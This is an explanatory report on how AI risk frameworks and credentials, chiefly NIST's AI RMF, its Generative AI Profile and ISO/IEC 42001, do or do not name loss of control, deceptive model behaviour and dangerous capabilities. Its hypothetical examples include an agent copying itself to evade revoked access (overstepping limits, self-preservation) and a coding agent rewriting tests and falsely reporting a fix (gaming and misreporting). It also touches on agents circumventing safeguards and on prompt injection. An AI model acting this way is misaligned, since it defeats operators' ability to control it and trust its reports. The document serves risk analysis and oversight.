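# How AI credentials and standards shape which AI risks practitioners learn to see

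## What are AI credentials, standards and frameworks?

AI credentials, standards and frameworks are the certificates and documents that organisations rely on to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. A framework is voluntary guidance on managing risk. A management-system standard contains requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, and an auditor can check whether the organisation meets them. A credential is a certificate for a person who has passed an exam based on a published syllabus, called the body of knowledge. The best-known examples are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the exam syllabuses of two professional associations, the IAPP and ISACA. Each describes which risks to look for, some in more detail than others.

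### Three kinds of document

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In 2020 Congress directed it to write guidance on AI risk, which it published as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. Following it is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in an international catalogue of AI policies, describes it as "non-binding". Each organisation also decides for itself how much risk to accept. In July 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, called NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or the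 Generative AI Profile for short. The main framework is now being revised, according to the project's web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management-system standard for any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue it jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in the technical committees that draft the texts. A "management system" here means the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation gets things done. The requirements therefore concern the organisation more than the software, and an organisation could meet them all and still run a mediocre AI system. It must have an AI policy, assess its AI risks, assess the impact of its systems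 and audit itself.

Adopting the standard is voluntary too; ISO/IEC call it "a strategic decision for an organization". An organisation has to meet the requirements once it wants the certificate or a customer writes the standard into a contract.

A body of knowledge is the published document that lists what a certification exam may test. It has no legal force, but candidates who ignore enough of it will fail the exam. The IAPP, a not-for-profit association founded in 2000, began with privacy professionals and now also covers AI governance, for which it issues the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. ISACA, an older association for people who audit, secure and manage information systems, is best known for its Certified Information Systems Auditor exam and now has AI credentials too.

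On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their official communications. The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a reader could easily think a federal notice about ordinary software was about such an intellect. Agencies have applied the order unevenly (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new name at the top but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" underneath.

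### Certificates for people and certificates for organisations

An individual earns a personal credential by passing an exam and keeps it when changing jobs. Every two years, AIGP holders must earn 20 continuing education credits and either pay a $250 maintenance fee or join IAPP for the credential to stay active, according to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026).

ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. An independent certification body sends auditors to an organisation to gather evidence and compare it with the requirements, then issues a certificate if the organisation conforms. An accreditation body checks the certification bodies. In the United States that is ANAB, which opened its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). An organisation must also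 run internal audits, using its own staff or outsiders working on its behalf, but these do not produce a certificate.

People confuse personal credentials such as the AIGP with company certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, partly because job advertisements and sales brochures use "certified" for both. Employing AIGP holders is neither required nor enough for a company to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Passing the AIGP exam is evidence of what one person knew on that day, and an audit is evidence about an organisation's processes, but neither tests a particular AI model.

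### How a syllabus becomes a count of questions

An exam blueprint shows candidates how much each topic matters, which a syllabus alone does not. It gives the number or share of questions that the certification body assigns to each part of the body of knowledge. The IAPP publishes a minimum and a maximum for each major area.

The AIGP body of knowledge has four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of development, and the governance of deployment and use. These are divided into 13 parts, which contain performance indicators, each a single task or ability that exam questions assess. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count towards the score, and candidates have two and three-quarter hours, according to IAPP's exam page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. In one sample question from the study guide,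 candidates identify the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment (to understand a system's potential benefits and harms).

If a blueprint allots four to six questions to a part of the syllabus with ten topics, and each question covers one topic, at least four topics go untested at any sitting. Candidates cannot know which ones, because the IAPP may ask about any topic it lists. It also runs several versions of the exam at once. Their questions differ, but all versions must follow the same blueprint, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. When the IAPP released its first AI syllabus, its certification director, Doug Forman, told its news service that he expected people to have some familiarity with whatever was on it.

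The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study, and a sensible candidate will spend most of them on the topics with the most questions. Candidates can skip a topic that has only one question with little effect on their score, and studying a topic outside the body of knowledge won't raise their score at all, however important that topic may be.

### Who the practitioners are, and what they do with a list

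The people who take these exams and apply these documents mostly come from privacy, compliance, audit, security and risk management, jobs that existed before the current wave of AI. IAPP's candidate handbook, *Certified AI Governance Professional* (2024), is also aimed at data scientists, project managers and social scientists. Banks are a good example of how the work is divided. The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, wrote a framework for its examiners on how banks use AI, and its contents list has separate headings for privacy, compliance, vendor risk, cybersecurity and internal audit (OCC, 2026).

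Most of these practitioners work at deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than at the developer that built it. This is because far more companies buy AI than train it. NIST notes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not realise their own use carries risks the developer did not consider. The developer may also not disclose how it measures risk. A compliance officer at an insurance firm therefore has to judge a model largely without the developer's internal information.

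What such a person does with a list of risks is usually quite mundane. They go down it and ask of each risk category, that is, each named type of harm or source of harm, whether it could arise in their organisation. Where the answer is yes, they write a row in a risk register, a table of risks with somebody responsible for each. Here is an invented example for a hospital that has bought a tool to summarise patient records:

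| Risk category | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A summary omits an allergy and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug | Medium | High | Doctors check each summary against the record | Medical director |
| Data privacy | The vendor keeps patient notes on its own servers | Low | High | The contract forbids storage; the hospital audits the vendor yearly | Privacy officer |
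| Harmful bias | Summaries are worse for patients whose notes are in a second language | Medium | Medium | Staff compare error rates every quarter | Quality manager |

The likelihood and severity columns reflect NIST's definition of risk, which combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how risk registers from separate technical programmes are combined into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise, covering AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risk. According to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the purpose is to express all of these risks in comparable financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide money and staff among them. A risk that is missing from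 the register has no owner and is not considered for funding.

### Loss of control, deceptive behaviour and dangerous capabilities

Three risk categories are of particular interest here because they are prominent in research on advanced AI and practitioners may not learn about them in training.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might put an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, in charge of its cloud servers. The agent might then copy itself to a second account and keep running after staff revoke its access. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a smaller event of this kind. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that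 compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator has imposed. Actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take don't count. Staff may well end a control incident within minutes by switching the agent off, but if that stops working, full loss of control begins.

Excluding attackers is useful because security staff already have procedures for hacked systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on AI incidents, similarly separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

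Deceptive model behaviour is behaviour that gives people a false picture of a model's actions, abilities or aims. For example, a coding agent that cannot get a program to pass its tests might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, then report that it has fixed the bug. The log of its edits would show that the report is false.

This is easy to confuse with confabulation, NIST's term for what most people call hallucination, in which a generative system confidently presents false content. Such errors occur because language models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence may be untrue. The hospital's faulty summary is an example. NIST's definition adds to the confusion by mentioning content "by which users may be misled or deceived", so anyone who searches the profile for the word "deceived" will find an entry about errors that involve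 no intent to deceive.

People can also deceive other people with AI. When a fraudster clones a finance director's voice to request a bank transfer, the model does exactly what its user wants. The Generative AI Profile covers some of this deception under "information integrity", which includes disinformation campaigns.

Telling these cases apart matters because each needs a different check. A doctor can check for confabulation by comparing the summary with the patient's record. An accounts clerk can check for a cloned voice by ringing the director back on a known number. Asking a deceptive model to confirm its account of its own work achieves little, because that account is already in doubt. Somebody has to look at records that the model did not write and cannot alter.

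Dangerous capabilities are abilities of a model that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone build mass-casualty weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. For example, a model might be able to guide a person with no scientific training through the production of a nerve agent. The danger comes from what the model can do, so it exists before anyone misuses it. This is hard to capture in a risk register built around events in one's own organisation, because an insurance firm that licenses such a model may never see a harmful request, and the victims would probably have no connection to the firm.

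The three can also combine. An agent with strong hacking skills has more ways to get around its operator's restrictions, and false reports would make the breach harder to find.

### What a list leaves out

These documents leave practitioners free to consider risks that aren't named in them. NIST designed its framework to address new risks as they emerge, and ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. A conscientious reader could use either text to identify the risk of an AI agent resisting shutdown.

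A privacy officer who has studied for 30 hours and has a register to complete will mostly start with the categories that have names. If she then finds that an AI agent's report does not match its log, she might file the mismatch as confabulation or as an ordinary software bug, or not file it at all. Her list guides her attention, so it may leave her unprepared to notice risks it does not name.

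## Which risks does the NIST framework name?

NIST's main framework sets out seven qualities that a trustworthy AI system should have and a process for finding where a system falls short of them, but it has no numbered list of risks. The Generative AI Profile, published eighteen months later, lists twelve. It covers dangerous capabilities under weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control and deceptive model behaviour have no entry, although a draft of the profile explicitly mentioned deceptive behaviour.

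### Harms and qualities

NIST says AI can harm individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. A diagram in the framework sorts examples into harms to people, organisations and ecosystems. For instance, a bank's model that turns down good borrowers harms people, and a leak of the bank's customer records harms both the customers and the bank.

These groups classify harm by who suffers it, so almost any risk fits into them. If an AI agent kept running after its operator revoked its access, a practitioner could record the damage under "organisations", but the grouping would not have helped her anticipate it.

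The NIST framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that doesn't do its job can't be trusted even if it is private or fair. The qualities can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate when data is scarce. The organisation has to settle such trade-offs itself.

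Deceptive behaviour would count against a system's transparency, which NIST defines as the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its output. NIST's advice on explaining AI systems is less useful here. NIST bases it on the stated assumption that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output, so the remedy is to describe how the system works and why it made a particular recommendation. When a coding agent rewrites its tests and reports that it has fixed the bug, its users understand the report, but the report is false, and a fuller explanation from the same agent might be false too.

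The closest thing to a risk list in the main framework is an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software. Most of its fourteen items concern data, testing and upkeep, such as training data that may be unrepresentative or out of date, and models that may need more frequent maintenance. Two items are closer to loss of control. One is the difficulty of predicting how large models with "emergent properties" (abilities or behaviours that nobody designed) will fail. The other is an inability to predict or detect the side effects of AI systems "beyond statistical measures". A researcher who studies loss of control would recognise the problem in both, but a newcomer would probably think of crashes and strange outputs. The words "deception", "misalignment" and "weapon" do not appear in the framework.

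### Govern, map, measure, manage

The framework divides the work of managing risk into four functions, which break down into 72 subcategories. Suppose the hospital that bought a tool to summarise patient records follows them:

- **Govern:** the hospital decides who answers for AI risk, trains its staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
- **Map:** a team writes down what the tool is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
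- **Measure:** the team tests the tool, for example by comparing summaries with the original records.
- **Manage:** managers decide whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first and what to do when something breaks.

NIST does not intend this as a checklist, and an organisation may choose only the subcategories that suit it.

For unfamiliar risks, the map function deserves the most attention because much of the later work depends on it. Of the thirteen subcategories on evaluating an AI system, eight refer back to what the organisation identified in the map function. If nobody at the hospital wrote down that an AI agent might misreport its own actions, those eight subcategories give staff no reason to test for it.

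As a partial safeguard, other subcategories tell organisations to keep looking for unanticipated and emergent risks, to consider how to track risks that are hard to measure, and to have procedures for previously unknown risks. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. This guidance would help a privacy officer who already suspects that a model is deceptive, or who has just had an incident, but it would be much less help to someone who has never heard of the problem.

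### When to stop a system

NIST says that when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, its development and use "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious damage is about to happen, people are already suffering severe harm, or "catastrophic risks are present".

This is strong advice for a voluntary document, and it covers both building and using a system. But the word "catastrophic" appears nowhere else in the framework, and NIST neither defines it nor gives an example. An AI system that helps someone make a nerve agent might qualify, as might an AI failure that brings down a payment system. Each organisation has to decide for itself which risks are catastrophic, and it can only stop for those it recognises.

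The framework also contains practical advice on shutting systems down. Its section on safety recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". MANAGE 2.4, a subcategory of the manage function, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and for people who know that this is their job. These measures may be enough for an agent that merely malfunctions. The framework does not mention the possibility that an agent might find a way around them, the situation that loss-of-control researchers worry about most.

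NIST's advice on where to start could even lead a team to give such an agent lower priority. NIST says that systems may call for higher initial priority if they deal directly with people or learned from sensitive data, and lower priority if they interact only with other computers and learned from non-sensitive data. An agent that manages cloud servers meets the condition about computers, but it may not meet the one about data, since its language model probably learned from text containing personal information. NIST adds that systems with no human users can still have downstream effects on safety and society, but a busy team could easily put the server agent behind a customer chatbot anyway.

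### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

The profile applies the framework to generative AI. In it, NIST defines twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system states with confidence |
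| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal or sensitive data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources, with damage to ecosystems |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting, distrusting or becoming attached to a system inappropriately |
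| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Help for attackers, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data and components from third parties that nobody has properly vetted or can trace |

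Tables of suggested actions follow the definitions, and each action has tags for the risks it addresses. A practitioner can therefore search for "confabulation" and find the relevant tests without reading the whole document, but cannot do this for "loss of control" because it has no tag.

A footnote in the profile offers one grouping of the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse by people, and broader harm to society. The malfunction group consists of confabulation, violent recommendations, data privacy, third-party components and bias. None of these five entries describes a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, though that would also be a malfunction.

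### Weapons and cyberattacks

The profile's clearest treatment of a dangerous capability concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST is concerned that language models could help people without scientific training gather and understand weapons knowledge, much of which is already public. The profile also discusses biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data. These tools might help design new harmful agents, which text-based models could not do as well.

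NIST broadened the CBRN category between the draft and the final version. *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment on the draft, quotes the category's title as "CBRN Information". The final title adds "or Capabilities", and the definition now includes design capabilities as well as information. This change brings the category closer to the idea of a dangerous capability.

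In 2024, NIST was cautious about how large the risk was. It cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine provided. It also pointed out that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. Those findings concern the models of the time, so they are not a reliable basis for practitioners to judge current ones.

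Many of the suggested actions for CBRN suit a model developer. They include writing a test plan before developing a highly capable model, bringing in national security professionals and having a plan to halt development. An insurance firm that licenses a model can do little of this, but it could check that its chatbot properly handles requests for help with making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, which NIST also suggests.

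Information security covers two different problems. One is that AI may make hacking easier. NIST cited reports that language models could already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, which fully counts as a dangerous capability. The other is that AI systems can themselves be attacked. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the system later reads, and the system may follow them and reveal private data.

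The NIST framework gives very little space to the risk of an AI agent acting without an attacker. One suggested action on security includes "autonomous agents" in a long list of threats, between reverse engineering and model theft, but does not explain what the threat is.

### False content and misplaced trust

The profile comes closest to covering deceptive model behaviour in its entry on confabulation. NIST notes that a system may make up the reasoning or citations it gives for an answer, leading people to trust the answer more than they should. A language model might also falsely claim to be human. According to NIST, how much language models can deceive people, and how they might do so, are "emerging areas of study".

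This is useful, and a careful reader could infer from it that a model's account of its own work may be unreliable. But NIST explains these cases, like any other false output, as a result of how models predict the next word, and the actions follow from that explanation. One is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, which would catch an invented court case but not the coding agent, whose report might contain no citations.

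Human-AI configuration covers mistakes people make when they interact with AI systems. Automation bias is deferring too much to an automated system, as when a doctor accepts a summary because the software is usually right. Algorithmic aversion is the opposite error, in which an expert rejects a system that would have helped. People may also treat a chatbot as if it were a person, or become emotionally dependent on it.

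Automation bias would make deception harder to detect, because people who defer to a system don't check it. Training staff to be more sceptical helps with a system's honest mistakes, but to detect deception they also need evidence the system could not have altered.

### The rule against speculative risks

NIST says in the profile that it focused on risks supported by empirical evidence at the time of writing, so it did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems." It added that future updates might include more risks.

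Such a rule is defensible. NIST asks organisations to rank risks by likelihood and severity, but nobody can say much about how likely an event is when it has never happened and the system involved does not exist yet. The main framework also warns that unrealistic expectations about risk can waste scarce resources, and a company with two compliance staff cannot assess every possible risk.

The CBRN entry fits the rule less well. It opens with "In the future", and the studies it cites found little effect. NIST acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the capabilities the entry describes. So the profile includes at least one risk that was largely a future risk in 2024. Perhaps having an "evidence base" meant that researchers had studied the question, whatever they found. By that standard, deceptive behaviour arguably qualified too, since researchers had already studied milder forms of it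 in existing models.

The rule also reflects what NIST considered to have enough evidence in July 2024, and evidence on deception and loss of control has grown since then. A practitioner who reads the profile today could easily take "speculative" as a current assessment, because nothing in the list of twelve risks shows that the assessment dates from 2024.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

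NIST posted a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. It approved the final text on 25 July. Both versions have twelve risks, but the definition of human-AI configuration changed considerably. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, reproduces the draft definitions, so it is possible to compare them with the final ones:

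| Item under human-AI configuration | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic aversion | Yes | Yes |
| Automation bias and over-reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Treating a system as if it were human | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional entanglement | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned or wrongly specified goals | Yes | No |
| Deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems | Yes | No |
| Abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by people | Yes | No |

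The item on misuse by people moved to the profile's general discussion of where risks come from. The items on misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour have no equivalent in that discussion, in the other eleven definitions, or in the sections that explain those definitions.

The draft described confabulation as confident but false content, and the final version adds that users "may be misled or deceived" by it. The draft listed deception as something an AI system might do, while the final definitions present it as something that may happen to a user who believes a false output.

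The draft didn't explain the subject very well either. It put deceptive behaviour in the middle of a long list and attributed it to "programming or anticipated human validation", a phrase few compliance officers would know how to interpret, though the draft at least gave them terms to look up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, asked NIST to add a separate category for misalignment risks. In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (1 June 2024), MIRI noted that the draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration. It defined misalignment risks as those that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. The new category would have included deception, manipulation of people, power-seeking and the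 use of AI agents without proper safeguards.

MIRI mainly argued that these problems need different tests and precautions from problems such as over-reliance. A company can reduce over-reliance by training its staff, for example, but that doesn't change the goals a model has learned. These problems can also arise without any human interaction, which makes "human-AI configuration" an odd category for them.

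MIRI also anticipated the objection that would appear in the final profile. It accepted that AI systems in 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that the risks "may seem speculative". It replied that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring for these risks. It also cited sycophancy in existing models, where a model tells users what it expects they want to hear. Sycophancy is good evidence that a model's behaviour can drift from what its developers intended, but weaker evidence for the graver risks on MIRI's list, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer.

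The final profile has no misalignment category. The two texts do not show why NIST removed the phrases from the draft or whether MIRI's comment influenced the decision.

Several of MIRI's smaller suggestions do have close counterparts in the final version of the profile. MIRI proposed regular reviews of safety guardrails, especially when a system operates in novel circumstances, and the profile contains that action almost word for word. It also closely matches MIRI's proposals on warning systems for use in a new domain, checking that security measures still work, and making sure that people can deactivate a system when necessary. MIRI had added "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" to the last of these, because a company may be reluctant to switch off something profitable, but the profile leaves that phrase out.

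Another small difference in wording changes the meaning. MIRI wanted organisations to evaluate a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", while NIST's version is to evaluate its "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". Under MIRI's wording, a tester would put an agent in a restricted environment and see whether it tries to get out, whereas under NIST's, a tester would more naturally play a malicious user who tries to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Both are worth doing, but an organisation could carry out NIST's action faithfully for years without ever testing whether the agent itself gets around the safeguards.

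### Separate guidance on dual-use models

NIST also covered dangerous capabilities in a separate document, AI 800-1. The first public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to work on advanced AI. A second draft with the same title (2025) has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. It is unclear whether NIST ever issued a final version.

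The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It means a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's examples include all three risk categories compared here: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The Generative AI Profile quotes part of the same definition in a footnote. The quoted part covers how such models are built, including their tens of billions of parameters, and how widely they apply. It ends before the examples of serious risk, so a practitioner who relied on the footnote would not learn that these models might evade human control.

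The AI 800-1 drafts are mainly about people misusing models. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the guidance but pointed out that accidents and misalignment still needed their own. The drafts are also written for developers, so a hospital or an insurer would have little reason to read them, even if it depends on a model that falls under the definition.

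### NIST's work in late 2026

NIST is revising the main framework, which it had originally planned to review formally by 2028. According to the web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House has instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That instruction does not concern loss of control, deceptive behaviour or dangerous capabilities, and it is not yet known whether the revised framework will cover them.

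On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. The profile is meant to guide operators towards particular risk management practices when they use AI. It would be a natural place to explain what "catastrophic" means, because a failure in these settings can endanger many people at once. The concept note is only an early step, so operators can't yet use it as they would a finished profile.

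Other projects deal with security and AI agents. The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) includes a preliminary draft of a profile on cybersecurity and AI, security controls for AI systems, and work on agent identities. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, for systems that act on a user's behalf. A reliable identity for each agent would help a company establish which agent deleted a file and whether it had permission. The company could then cut off an agent that exceeded its authority. But an agent with a valid identity and the right permissions could still give a false account of what it had done.

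Some of NIST's newer work names the risks that the profile left out. *NIST Report Spotlights Key Obstacles in Monitoring Deployed AI Systems*, a summary by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, describes a NIST report that includes looking for "deceptive tendencies within the model" in security monitoring. The report also identifies a lack of good techniques for detecting subtle deception. NIST's guidance on control incidents, written with NSA and CISA, covers agents that break their operator's limits.

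NIST now advises organisations to monitor for deception by models, but that advice is in specialist reports. A practitioner who works only from the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile will not come across it.

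## What does ISO/IEC 42001 ask an organisation to look for?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to look for risks to its own AI objectives and for harm that its AI systems could do to people and society. NIST's Generative AI Profile names twelve risks, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a process for the organisation to find, rank and treat risks itself. Its annexes suggest controls, objectives and sources of risk, but do not mention loss of control, deceptive model behaviour or dangerous capabilities. Human oversight comes up several times, but only in guidance that an organisation can leave out without giving a reason.

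ISO sells the standard, so a practitioner may well read a vendor's summary first. But India has adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains all of it. A Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 from 2026 has the prefix "EN", which marks a European standard. Organisations in all these places get the same prompts and omissions.

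### Risk assessment

An organisation needs AI objectives before it can assess risks under this standard. These might include treating customers fairly or keeping their data private. It also needs criteria that separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment with four steps:

1. Identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". (ISO counts good surprises as risks too.)
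2. Estimate how each risk would affect the organisation, individuals and societies, and how likely it is.
3. Compare the results with the criteria.
4. Decide which risks to treat first.

An organisation's choice of objectives affects which problems it looks for. If a company's only objective is to answer customers quickly, an AI agent that does so while keeping false records will seem to be doing well. The company has more reason to check what the agent is really doing if its objectives also include security and accountability.

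The standard calls for organisations to assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk "where applicable". Like NIST's rule against speculative risks, this discourages teams from filling a register with far-fetched risks, but it could also discourage them from recording unfamiliar ones. However, "where applicable" allows a team to record an unfamiliar risk without estimating its likelihood.

An organisation has to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. If a company gives its chatbot permission to make payments, for example, it must reassess the risks even if the next yearly review is months away. This is a strength of the standard, because new permissions often turn a harmless fault into an expensive one.

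Clause 4.1 does name one subject that every organisation must consider: the organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". Other ISO management-system standards contain the same sentence. An organisation may decide that climate change is irrelevant to its AI systems, but only after considering it. The committee could have added a similar sentence about loss of control, also leaving the answer open.

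### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation chooses how to treat each risk and selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It then compares its controls with those in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one, and adds any others it needs.

This comparison is good at catching forgotten controls. For example, a team that has put a limit on refunds might notice that it never arranged to keep logs. It is much less likely to catch a forgotten risk, because the team chooses its controls for the risks it has already written down.

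The results go into the statement of applicability, where the organisation lists its controls and justifies including or excluding them. A control might be unnecessary because the risk assessment gives no reason for it, or because no law or contract requires it. The statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified, so an auditor can pick a risk and ask which control deals with it. But if nobody identified a risk, nothing in the statement shows that it is missing.

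Finally, the responsible managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present, so each organisation decides when to stop using its own criteria.

### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers the system's deployment, its intended use and its "foreseeable misuse". The organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment, so the risk register can include harm to outsiders even when the organisation itself loses nothing.

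Dangerous capabilities fit most easily under this part of the standard. A developer that can foresee someone using its model to make a nerve agent has to assess the consequences. But the guidance doesn't prompt developers to think of that example. It lists national security among the areas that AI may affect, but the misuse it describes is election interference and deepfakes. Its other examples include biased criminal justice, refused loans and self-driving cars that injure people.

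The guidance on security has a similar limit. It names three attacks on AI systems: data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model stealing, and model inversion (working out private training data from a model's output). It does not mention that an AI system might help someone attack other computers.

### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A has nine areas:

| Area | Controls | What they cover |
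|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, fitting it to other policies and reviewing it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles and letting people report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Recording the data, tools, computers and people behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals and society, and keeping the results |
| System life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents and event logs |
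| Data | 5 | Acquiring, checking, tracing and preparing data |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Informing users, receiving complaints and communicating incidents |
| Use | 3 | Responsible use, in line with the system's intended purpose |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities and dealing with suppliers and customers |

Many of these controls call for a document, such as a deployment plan or a record of where data came from, but a well-documented agent may still do something nobody told it to do.

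Some controls would help with deceptive behaviour even though they don't mention it. An organisation that adopts the event-log control must keep logs at least while a system is in use. It may also need a process for employees to raise concerns and a way for outsiders to report harm. For example, a customer's complaint that a refund never arrived could expose a false report that the agent's operators had believed.

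None of the 38 controls is about human oversight. Annex B, which has guidance on putting the controls into practice, includes advice that organisations should consider oversight when they assign roles and design systems, that users may need to know "how and when to override the system", and that human reviewers can have authority to overrule it. The word "controllability" occurs once, unexplained, in a list of things to consider during development.

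The difference affects what an organisation has to justify. If it leaves out the control on event logs, it must give a reason in its statement of applicability. If it keeps the control on responsible use but ignores the guidance on human reviewers, it does not have to give a reason. It must still consider the guidance in Annex B when it implements its controls, and an auditor can ask whether it did.

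Decommissioning, or taking a system out of service permanently, has no control of its own either. It appears in a control that requires the organisation to record the people and skills involved at each stage of a system's life, and Annex C lists it as a possible source of problems. The guidance on technical documents suggests a plan for failures, which might include returning to an earlier version or turning off features. The standard does not require an organisation to show that it can shut a system down.

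### Annex C and its prompts for risk

Annex C is the nearest thing in ISO/IEC 42001 to a list of risks. ISO labels it "informative", which means it contains no requirements. The annex says its contents are not exhaustive and not all of them will apply to every organisation.

ISO/IEC 42001 lists eleven possible objectives: accountability, AI expertise, good training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency with explainability. It also lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system life cycle, and the readiness of the technology.

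Two of these entries come close to covering loss of control. Maintainability concerns an organisation's ability to modify a system to correct defects, which an agent that resists correction would undermine. The entry on automation is a single sentence stating that the level of automation can affect concerns "such as safety, fairness or security". Most readers would probably record only that the system makes decisions without a person checking them.

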